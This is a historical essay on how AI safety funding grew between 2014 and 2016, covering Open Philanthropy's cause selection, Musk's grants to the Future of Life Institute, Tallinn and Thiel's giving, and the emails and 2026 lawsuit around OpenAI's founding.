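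GiveWell had interviewed some of the guests the year before, so their earlier views are on record. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who was president of the main American AI society by the time of the conference, doubted that machines would improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he gives the example of an assistant program he had worked on, which could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Both men went to Puerto Rico and signed the letter.

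They could have signed the letter without changing their minds. In the letter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces in full, the signatories noted steady progress in AI and predicted huge benefits. They recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls", but did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Loss of control came up only in a longer research agenda attached to the letter, as one topic among many. Mitchell had already told GiveWell that AI researchers should think "at least a little bit" about the dangers, and Dietterich had told it that he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on AI safety. Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed and later became one of the best-known critics of Bostrom's view.

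The number of signatures is not very informative either, because signing took so little effort. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 scientists and safety researchers on 11 January. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported more than 4,000 signatures a week later, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

Karnofsky saw this problem. He wrote that he had not taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Drawing also on reports from the conference, he concluded only that his old guess about strong hidden counterarguments was wrong. GiveWell's 2015 report went further, arguing that the letter was a reason for concern whatever the signatories believed. If they meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without considering the question, then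 the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so. This reasoning is defensible if the question is whether experts had a refutation, since none had emerged in either case, but it doesn't help to show that the danger is large.

### Warnings from before the book

Four scientists warned publicly about AI before *Superintelligence* came out, which is evidence that the book did not start the change in expert opinion. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, two months before the book. Hawking and Russell wrote it with Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They began with the Hollywood AI film *Transcendence* and argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. The Future of Humanity Institute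 quoted their complaint that there was little serious research outside four small non-profit institutes: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

Russell's concern long predated *Superintelligence*, which at most gave him another occasion to express it in public. Chace reports in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell had been thinking for more than twenty years about what would happen if AI succeeded, and that his 1994 textbook ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), show him discussing how hard it is to specify a machine's goals and citing Bostrom's paperclip argument from earlier work. Karnofsky listed Russell's agreement as one of the things that were surprising, but his own colleagues had heard Russell's views about four months before the book was published.

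Russell also told GiveWell that his colleagues kept quiet because they associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, took warnings as attacks on their field, and had more immediate problems to work on. He thought the best next step might be a one- or two-week retreat for about a dozen researchers to work out a technical framework. The Puerto Rico conference was bigger and shorter, but the idea of bringing researchers together did not depend on Bostrom's book. Russell later drafted the open letter, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*.

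The early warnings make it harder to credit the book, but they also raise a problem for supply-side explanations in general. Russell told GiveWell that the case for delay was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress in many parts of AI had sped up. Hawking and colleagues also began with recent progress, citing self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri. Galef (2015) announced the open letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* and wrote that rapid progress was making the research timely. If AI results had already made the subject respectable, the book may have been well received because of them, and it would then be partly a mediator of capability shocks.

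An earlier panel supports this reading. In 2008 and 2009 the American AI society held a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Horvitz and Selman, with Dietterich as a member. By Russell's account, it mainly concluded that dangerous AI was too far off to be a present concern. Six years later Horvitz and Selman were helping to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and all three signed a letter that called research on the subject timely. The letter attributed this to progress in AI, but Bostrom's book had also been published in those six years, and CSER and FLI had been founded. AI researchers would also be more likely to sign a letter that praised their progress than one that told them a philosopher had found something wrong with it.

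The op-ed was not purely a response to AI progress either. Moss (2014) points out that three of its four writers, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, were already on the advisory board of CSER, an organisation that existed to study such dangers. They used the article to draw attention to CSER and three similar organisations. They may have opened with AI progress because it was the easiest way to get newspaper readers to take the rest seriously. The op-ed shows that the public warnings predated the book, but it does not show that the arguments and organisations behind those warnings were unimportant.

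Besides making the subject respectable, AI progress weakened Karnofsky's main objection of 2012. Open Philanthropy's longer version of his account lists deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, among the secondary reasons he changed his mind. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also assumed that people would generally be able to see how a program reached its decisions, and both techniques made this very hard. He counted the book's reception as a separate and more important reason, but the reasons overlap. The reception impressed him partly because no AI researcher used the distinction between tools and agents. Researchers who were watching reinforcement learning succeed had less reason to use it.

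### Memory and the written record

Karnofsky wrote his account two years after the book came out, when he already had a large AI programme to explain. Older documents confirm some of it. Open Philanthropy's progress report of March 2015 lists the Puerto Rico conference as a "major update", together with the open letter and Musk's gift. *Superintelligence* appears only as a source of arguments that staff had wanted to discuss with mainstream computer scientists, and there is nothing about a surprising reception. This may not mean much, since the report also covered pandemics, geoengineering and solar storms, and had only a few lines on AI. But contemporary evidence is strongest for the conference, and the claim that the book's reception was the most dramatic step rests mainly on Karnofsky's memory.

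His June 2014 note also makes that step look smaller. Before the public had reacted to the book, he already guessed that experts had neglected the problem, and he hoped to make it a priority if he was right. The reception seems to have confirmed a suspicion he had formed in San Francisco over the previous year. He may have remembered it as more dramatic because a famous book is easier to recall than a series of conversations with friends.

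There are still good reasons to take the account seriously. He had criticised MIRI publicly, and in this account he publicly admitted error and described his reasons for changing his mind as "far from conclusive". He also volunteered less flattering explanations. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from FHI, and he conceded that his changing social circle had played a part. He considered that part relatively minor, though he is not the best judge of this. MIRI had also become better run, and he had grown warmer towards effective altruists in general, which made him more willing to trust their arguments.

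By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the danger was real. He was less sure that work on it needed Open Philanthropy's money, because the book, the letter and Musk's gift might have persuaded other donors too.

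## Was Good Ventures' money already looking for causes?

Good Ventures was founded in 2011 with a fortune to give away and no settled list of causes. It gave nothing to AI safety until August 2015. Its research partner, GiveWell, spent those four years working out how to choose causes, and AI was a candidate throughout. The decisions on AI in early 2015 and May 2016 both came within about three months of deadlines staff had set well beforehand.

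### The fortune and the method

Dustin Moskovitz helped found Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008. In 2010 he and Cari Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. They were the youngest couple to have done so, according to Good Ventures' *Giving away a Facebook fortune*.

Most of the fortune was in shares of Facebook, which was private until May 2012. *Facebook IPO* (Primack, 2012) valued Moskovitz's stake at about $5 billion at the offering price of $38 a share. He sold nothing in the offering, and the price then halved. That September, *Facebook co-founder Moskovitz sells more stock* (Associated Press, 2012) reported that he had sold 5.7 million shares in three days for more than $108 million. He still had about 126 million shares, worth $2.4 billion at that week's price. Five years after the couple signed the pledge, Forbes put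 their fortune at more than $9 billion, according to *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy).

The supply of money therefore grew a great deal between 2012 and 2015, but it was ample from the start. In those three days of September 2012, Moskovitz raised about sixty times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014.

Tuna, a former newspaper reporter who ran the foundation, had no favourite cause. In The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, she described having a "blank slate", which she hoped to make an advantage. She and Moskovitz met GiveWell in early 2011 and admired its rigour and openness, she recalls in Good Ventures' *Teaming Up With GiveWell*. Good Ventures gave GiveWell $50,000 in December 2011 and announced a partnership in June 2012, according to its grant page, *GiveWell*.

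In September 2011, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any opportunity in any field. Until then, GiveWell had looked for charities in a few fields chosen in advance, and only for charities that could use almost any amount of money. It planned to spend about a quarter of its research staff's time on Labs, and donors had promised the project at least $1 million. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* that by May 2012 the project's main work was choosing causes.

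Staff thought that most foundations chose their causes "from the heart" and became systematic only afterwards. They suspected that the choice of cause made most of the difference to how much good a donor did. GiveWell's *Strategic Cause Selection* lists the qualities they were looking for:

- a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be;
- a shortage of people who could close the gap through business or politics;
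- a shortage of other strong funders;
- good results from the strong funders already there.

The last two are in tension. A donor's success in a field suggests that the field is promising, but it is also a reason to put money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy later faced this problem when Musk gave $10 million to AI safety.

In September 2013, GiveWell (2013) said that Good Ventures was interested in cause selection for its own purposes and that staff would move from brief investigations to "deep dives". GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. By then staff had reduced their criteria to three: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (then called "crowdedness"), and tractability (how likely a donor is to make a difference).

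In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) applied the three criteria to disasters that could worsen humanity's long-term future. They scored well on importance, especially for anyone who cares about future generations, and were uncrowded because future generations can't hold today's governments to account. Apart from climate change and nuclear security, Berger knew of no such risk that received even $10 million a year from philanthropists. The disasters scored poorly on tractability because humanity has little practice at preventing them.

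Berger also had a general reason to worry more about new technologies than about asteroids or volcanoes. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years, which would be unlikely if natural dangers were large. With a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 300,000 years would be about 4 per cent. There is no comparable record for technologies that are decades old or don't exist yet. A funder that thought very powerful AI was possible therefore had reason to look at AI even without a new AI result.

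### From the first talks to a major priority

GiveWell was discussing AI before GiveWell Labs existed. It lists a conversation with MIRI's staff in February 2011, and others that year with Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's major donors. In an account Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Karnofsky dates the idea for GiveWell Labs to February or March 2011. He thinks the two were probably connected. He was starting to consider projects that GiveWell's existing method could not assess, and more people were asking him about giving to MIRI. So AI was already a known candidate when Open Philanthropy began its search, and in 2012 Karnofsky published his case against funding MIRI.

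Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI's staff, however. In 2013 he and two scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, met them to discuss MIRI's strategy. GiveWell began investigating AI risk in January 2014. On the 16th of that month, ten days before the news of DeepMind's sale, Karnofsky spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. In the transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he told them that he was interested in global catastrophic risks.

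His colleagues were less keen on AI. In a June 2014 post, Berger ranked it third of three contenders, behind biosecurity and geoengineering research, and guessed it would get less money than either. He was inclined to defer to the many AI researchers who weren't worried. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported them, and thought it might be worth paying for one even if the researchers turned out to be right. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did.

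Staff then paused the investigation to wait for FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. GiveWell's March 2015 *Open Philanthropy Project Update* called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment". Staff still ranked it below biosecurity and thought the field too thin to need a full-time specialist.

GiveWell gave conflicting accounts of how firm this decision was. In its write-up of the FLI grant that August, it said it had identified AI as a priority cause in March. A month later, in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), a second progress report with the same title, staff wrote that in March they hadn't yet determined how to prioritise it. The March ranking fits the second account better, because AI was on a fairly long list and whether it would get any money was still undecided.

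The first money followed from Musk's gift. Staff watched FLI's grant competition to see whether good proposals would go unfunded. Amodei and Howie Lempel, the programme officer for catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals and decided FLI's $6 million wouldn't be enough. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. They attended the selection panel's meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel had judged strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) records the same sum, awarded in August.

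The grant supplied about a sixth of the money available for the awards. It also solved a problem caused by Musk's requirement that FLI spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted roughly equal sums each year, so every one- or two-year project FLI accepted would have left some of the later money unspent. GiveWell also persuaded some applicants to spread their projects over a longer period. It thought FLI was very unlikely to have funded the extra proposals without the grant, though some might have found money elsewhere.

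In September, staff reported that they had raised the priority of AI. They had begun working on a trial basis with Daniel Dewey, who surveyed the field for them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that AI would be a major priority. CHAI's $5.6 million was about 85 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI work between then and December. It was the first AI grant to meet the $5 million minimum for a "big bet", as defined in March 2015. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years.

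### Staff time was scarcer than money

In the May 2016 announcement, GiveWell's Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was making a larger bet on AI than on any other cause that year, in senior staff time though not necessarily in money. Staff time was the scarcer of the two. He wasn't sure they would find very large grants to make, and he knew of few "shovel-ready" ones, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Because Open Philanthropy was short of capacity relative to its funds, he preferred by default causes with plenty of shovel-ready grants, but he chose AI even though it offered few.

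Staff spent the time preparing. Over about two months, they asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, looking particularly for sceptics, and spoke to 25 of them. They also worked with advisers on which technical problems mattered most and when transformative AI might arrive.

The rest of Good Ventures' giving was small for the same reason. According to Open Philanthropy, the foundation hoped to give away several billion dollars over the coming decades, which implied hundreds of millions a year at the peak. In 2014 it gave about $15 million to GiveWell's recommended charities and $8 million to projects that Open Philanthropy recommended. The total was about 0.25% of a $9 billion fortune. In a post on whether to give faster, GiveWell acknowledged that it could recommend far more without much reducing what would be left for later, but staff chose to hire and learn first.

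Good projects were scarce too. According to GiveWell, FLI's applicants asked for nearly $100 million, but about $7.2 million was enough to fund all the proposals the panel judged strongest. FLI may have contributed to the shortage. It told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and GiveWell suspected that this pressure to keep budgets small was one reason some strong teams at leading institutions withdrew.

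The size of the fortune therefore doesn't easily explain the timing or size of the AI grants. The grants came to about $7.8 million by the end of 2016, and a couple with half the wealth could have paid for them more than five hundred times over. Wealth mattered more at an earlier stage because a donor who expects to give away billions, unlike a donor with $10 million, has reason to pay a research team for years to compare causes.

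The expected scale of giving also affected what the team looked for. For 2014, staff aimed to find causes to which they could commit $5 million to $30 million a year each. Even the lower figure was nearly three times what the whole AI safety field spent that year. MIRI and FHI could not have absorbed that much money without changing radically. That may be one reason most of the 2016 money went to start a new centre, though Karnofsky also wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the work, and few of them were at the existing institutes.

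Little of the money reached researchers before 2017. CHAI spent hardly any of its grant in 2016. If FLI's grant winners spent Open Philanthropy's share at the same rate as Musk's, that share accounts for roughly a tenth of the rise in the field's spending that year. Good Ventures' wealth therefore only weakly explains the growth in spending up to the end of 2016, but it explains the new commitments donors made that year much better.

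### Did Musk's gift make AI less neglected?

In early 2015, Karnofsky worried that he had been convinced too late, because the same events might have convinced other donors. In that case, the cause would no longer be neglected and Open Philanthropy's money would do more good elsewhere.

Publicity about a danger can either raise or lower giving by a funder that looks for neglected causes, whereas a simple demand-side explanation predicts that more alarm leads to more giving. Publicity makes the danger more credible, but it also suggests that somebody else will pay to address it. A capability shock that frightened many rich people in California could therefore have led Open Philanthropy to give less.

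Others' activity slowed it down at first. Staff stopped investigating in 2014 because FLI was planning a conference, and after Musk's gift they waited to see what gaps it would leave. About seven months passed between the gift and their own grant, although most of that was the time FLI needed to run its competition.

By September 2015 the field's growth had become a reason to do more. GiveWell had previously thought there were too few people and projects to justify a full-time specialist, and now thought the growing interest might call for one. A donor can find little to fund in a field with almost nobody in it, however neglected it is. Musk's money had attracted applicants, some of them very good, and Open Philanthropy could support them without having to find them first. This was the fourth quality on the 2012 list, good results from another funder, and here it outweighed the third.

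By May 2016 Musk was putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and GiveWell's Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale who was concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky thought the case that AI risk was neglected was "fairly strong" but left "plenty of room for doubt", since several rich AI laboratories had expressed interest and might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

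No amount of activity by others may have been enough to put Karnofsky off. Open Philanthropy regarded AI risk as neglected when a handful of people worked on it, and still did after Musk's $10 million and a famous book. These views were consistent, because Karnofsky was comparing the work being done with the work that would be useful. But a cause that someone already considers enormously important will nearly always look neglected by that standard. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, now says it will work in crowded fields if they are important enough. The worry about neglect probably affected when the first grant came and how much staff checked beforehand more than whether they would fund work on AI risk at all.

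### Why the money did not move until 2015

Moskovitz and Tuna promised their fortune to charity in 2010 and met GiveWell in early 2011, but they gave nothing to AI safety for another four years. Anyone who attributes the field's growth to their wealth has to explain that delay.

Most of the delay had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy was slow to make large commitments to anything, and its first full-time hire to run a cause, criminal justice reform, started in late August 2015, the same month as the FLI grant. In March 2015, AI was still a lower priority than biosecurity, though it should have come first if alarm about AI had been driving the decision. AI did move ahead that summer, when GiveWell spent so long on the FLI grant that the search for a biosecurity specialist suffered, which staff regretted. But they explained that an opportunity had come up, and Musk's competition had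 fixed dates.

The decisions also came roughly when staff had planned to make them. Before *Superintelligence* came out or FLI announced its conference, staff had set a goal of committing to causes among the global catastrophic risks by the end of 2014. In March 2015 GiveWell reported that it had met the spirit of this goal about a month late. In the report of 17 September 2015, staff hoped to decide within six months whether to hire someone for AI, and to be spending most of their effort on grants by then. Those six months ended on 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol.

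The announcement in May came several weeks later than planned in a schedule that staff had published before AlphaGo's first match, played in secret against Fan Hui. The grants that followed were also part of a wider increase in giving. Open Philanthropy had expected to give significantly more in 2016, and its team had roughly doubled in a year, according to Good Ventures. The timing of the announcement is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo prompted it, since a major decision on AI was due that spring anyway.

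Open Philanthropy's schedule can explain the timing of its decision but not why it chose AI. If the question had come up in 2012, with the same fortune and much the same criteria, Karnofsky would probably have turned AI down, because he still believed that experts had good reasons to ignore it. He no longer believed that by 2015. He later came to a new view of how soon transformative AI might arrive, partly because of progress in AI, and this helped make AI a major priority instead of one cause among many.

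## Why did Musk, Tallinn and OpenAI's founders pay for new institutions?

Good Ventures paid researchers to compare causes for years before it gave anything to AI safety. The technology founders who also gave to the field had no such staff. They relied on arguments they had read and on conversations, and they had different aims. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel gave to the same institute, but Tallinn wanted research on how to keep AI safe, while Thiel hoped the institute would speed AI up. Elon Musk paid for research grants in January 2015, and by the end of the year he and Sam Altman had started a laboratory to build advanced AI because they didn't want Google to build it first.

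### Tallinn and Thiel

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. He had taken up MIRI's arguments before 2012. According to CSER's *Jaan Tallinn*, he founded the Cambridge centre with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and also co-founded FLI in Boston.

Tallinn's donations were small by later standards. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of lifetime totals that it last updated in April 2026, credits him with $1,631,447, including matching funds. He probably mattered more as a founder. Musk was already an adviser to Tallinn's Cambridge centre when he made his gift (CSER, 2015), and he made it through FLI, Tallinn's Boston institute. Without FLI, Musk would have had to find somebody else to advertise the grants and judge the proposals.

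Tallinn's giving fits the supply-side explanation better than anyone else's, since he had the money and the argument before there was much to be alarmed about. But he was also an investor in DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, and what he saw there may have made him work harder after 2012. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI's press release on the 2015 grants, quotes him comparing advanced AI to a rocket, which needs acceleration first and steering once it picks up speed. On that view, progress does increase the need for safety work, though Tallinn himself had started funding it very early.

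Thiel had also made his money in technology, and he began supporting MIRI before Tallinn's institutes existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his first support between 2004 and 2009, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total at $1,627,000, within $5,000 of Tallinn's, but lists it as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the past five years.

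In a later talk, Thiel recalled the Singularity Institute as a group that wanted faster technological progress, with a little care. When he caught up with its people in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he came to think they wanted to slow it down, which he called "Luddite". He may remember the change as larger than it was, because the institute had been writing about how to make AI "friendly" since its early years. But his account explains why an investor who knew DeepMind well didn't give more to AI safety as DeepMind succeeded. He liked the progress and was still willing to put money into AI, since OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 named him among its backers.

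Tallinn and Thiel had heard many of the same arguments, yet they gave the same institute almost the same amount for nearly opposite reasons. Whether a technology fortune was available for AI safety depended on what its owner believed, even when the owner knew the field personally.

### Musk's $10 million and the 37 grants

FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference, which he had attended. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

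FLI's open letter, which those researchers had signed, helps explain why Musk gave when he did and why he gave to research. Until then he had little sign that respected AI researchers would do this work if someone paid for it. The letter can't explain his worry, which went back to his lunch with Demis Hassabis about three years earlier. The quotation also comes from FLI's publicity, and FLI had organised the letter, so it had an obvious interest in this account of the gift.

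The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for proposals the same month. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million would set up research centres on AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. Research had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, and work on "the standard goal of making AI more capable" was not eligible. FLI also wanted projects that the usual government and corporate funders would be unlikely to support.

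Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, wrote that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter of about 300 applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. The 37 winners, named on 1 July, were about one in eight of the applicants and received about 7 per cent of the $100 million that applicants had requested in total. The average request was about $330,000 and the average award was about $190,000, or about $150,000 without the $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre.

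The winners had little in common beyond the label. Three teams worked on teaching machines to learn what people want by watching them, and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human ones. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, one of the doubters GiveWell had interviewed the year before, won a grant to study how a learning system can detect things its designers never thought of. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) also highlighted a project on keeping robots and other intelligent weapons under human control.

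The 300 applications do not prove that researchers were waiting for money, because applying took little work and many academics will write a page for a chance at $300,000. The first stage for a project grant required a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV, and applicants did not need to have published anything relevant. GiveWell thought the field of applicants strong overall, but its staff found far fewer very strong proposals than they had expected from FLI's poll of its reviewers.

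GiveWell also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If alarm about deep learning had created the demand for these grants, one would expect more of the projects to be about it. GiveWell attributed the shortfall to small budgets, which it suspected had driven some strong teams away. Companies were also bidding for people who worked on deep learning.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* tried to judge what the programme had achieved. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run it, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the money. Eight grants went to people or groups within effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway, and the same was true of at least some of the six policy and strategy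 projects. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who mention safety in a proposal and then carry on with what they were already doing. It had not looked closely at most of the projects and had little confidence in these judgements, but they suggest that much of the work Musk funded was not new.

### The emails that led to OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, five weeks before FLI named its winners, Altman emailed Musk about a different plan. In the email, which became public during their later lawsuit, Altman said he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investment company he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty best researchers.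 Some kind of non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and if the project worked, the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would begin with seven to ten people. Altman proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Good Ventures was giving away. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

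By 20 November the plan was a non-profit called YC AI, with Altman, Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board and two outsiders to be added later. Altman wanted its bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk did not object to sharing the board, but he did object to the connection with YC, and he thought an ordinary company alongside a non-profit would probably work better.

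Much of the rest of the correspondence is about hiring. Musk wrote on 8 December that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. His draft opening promised to benefit humanity and to keep the power of AI from becoming too concentrated. Altman's version dropped most of the language about power, and neither draft mentioned danger. On 11 December, launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team's pay rose from $175,000 to $275,000, so each of them earned more in a year than the average FLI team received for its whole project.

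None of these messages mentions a particular AI result. The emails released in 2024 have a gap between late June and late November, and AlphaGo privately beat Fan Hui during that gap, in October. But by then Altman and Musk had already agreed on the laboratory's purpose.

DeepMind's progress appears more clearly as a motive after OpenAI had started. On 19 February 2016, three weeks after *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. Three days later Musk said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Musk didn't mention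 Go, and parts of the first email are blacked out. But this looks like a capability shock, or something close to one, and it made a developer spend more on building AI.

### A billion dollars on paper

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015, Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give.

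In a March 2024 statement on its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total of about $135 million over several years was a little more than Altman and Brockman's original target, but less than a seventh of the announced sum. Musk stopped paying during an argument over control in late 2017, and Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs for a time.

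OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge was mainly a way to recruit. It may have worked, since a researcher considering an offer from Google would want to know that the new laboratory could survive. But counting the pledge as money available in 2015 would greatly overstate how much private wealth went into AI that year. Musk's own share was still about four times what he gave to FLI.

### What Musk told the court

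Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the non-profit's purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He testified under oath that he had decided a non-profit was needed after talking to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he thought was not worried enough about the dangers of AI (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). Google was leading the field at the time with DeepMind. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's account of a 2015 meeting at which Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the jury that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists".

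The insult to Musk can't be the whole reason. More than a year earlier, he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind because he didn't want Page to control AI. Altman had the same worry about Google in May 2015, and no one had insulted him. Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but in an email Altman proposes it and Musk says it may be worth discussing. The testimony and the email are hard to reconcile unless the two men had talked about the idea before.

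But on the main point, his testimony matches what he wrote before the lawsuit. In April 2016 he told an aide that OpenAI existed to make sure no one company or person controlled AI. In early 2018, when he wanted Tesla, his car company, to absorb OpenAI, he was still writing about the chance of becoming "a counterweight to Google".

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury, "What he cares about is Elon Musk being at the top." If so, safety was at best a secondary motive for Musk. Savitt's evidence came largely from 2017, when OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars and started planning a company that could raise the money. In a second statement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, complete control and to be chief executive, and left after the others refused. Musk admitted in court that he had sought control, but said he expected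 his share to fall below half within a few years.

Musk's conduct in 2017 is weak evidence about his motives in 2015, when he accepted a board on which he would have had one vote in five. It is also hard to tell from his actions whether he wanted control for its own sake or for the sake of safety. A man who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who trusts his own judgement more than anyone else's, would behave much like a man who simply wants control. Musk and OpenAI also both had money at stake in the answer, because Musk now owns a competing AI company.

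The court did not have to choose between these accounts. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

### Fear of a rival

Whichever account of Musk is right, OpenAI's founders acted because of who was ahead in AI, a motive that doesn't fit neatly into either kind of explanation. Their wealth alone can't explain the timing, and Altman's email wasn't a response to a capability shock. He assumed AI was coming and asked who should have it. If a trusted university had owned DeepMind and the results had been the same, his argument for a new laboratory would have lost its main premise.

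The definitions used so far give OpenAI a supply-side explanation, but they are a little too broad, because they count every motive other than alarm at an AI result as supply-side. It is more accurate to say that the founders' money made OpenAI possible and Google's lead prompted them to start it.

AI progress still contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding. Page wanted DeepMind because of its Atari program, and Google's lead would have been smaller had it not bought DeepMind. A defender of a demand-side explanation could therefore fairly give the Atari results part of the credit for OpenAI, even if they didn't change Altman's or Musk's expectations.

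Supply-side explanations also apply to DeepMind, since Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had all invested in it. Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. People who had spent years warning about advanced AI, or paying others to do so, thus helped create both the company that frightened Musk and the one he founded in response, so DeepMind's later achievements were not a shock from outside their circle.

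### Whether to count OpenAI

OpenAI was set up to build the powerful AI that safety researchers were worried about. Its founders would have said that this was a kind of safety work, because a laboratory with good intentions and no shareholders would be a better owner of such AI than Google. Altman's proposed bylaw on dangerous technology shows that he had given safety some concrete thought.

Others in the field thought the plan made things worse. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its science would help recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. Their exchange did not address the larger worry that a second well-funded laboratory would give DeepMind a reason to hurry.

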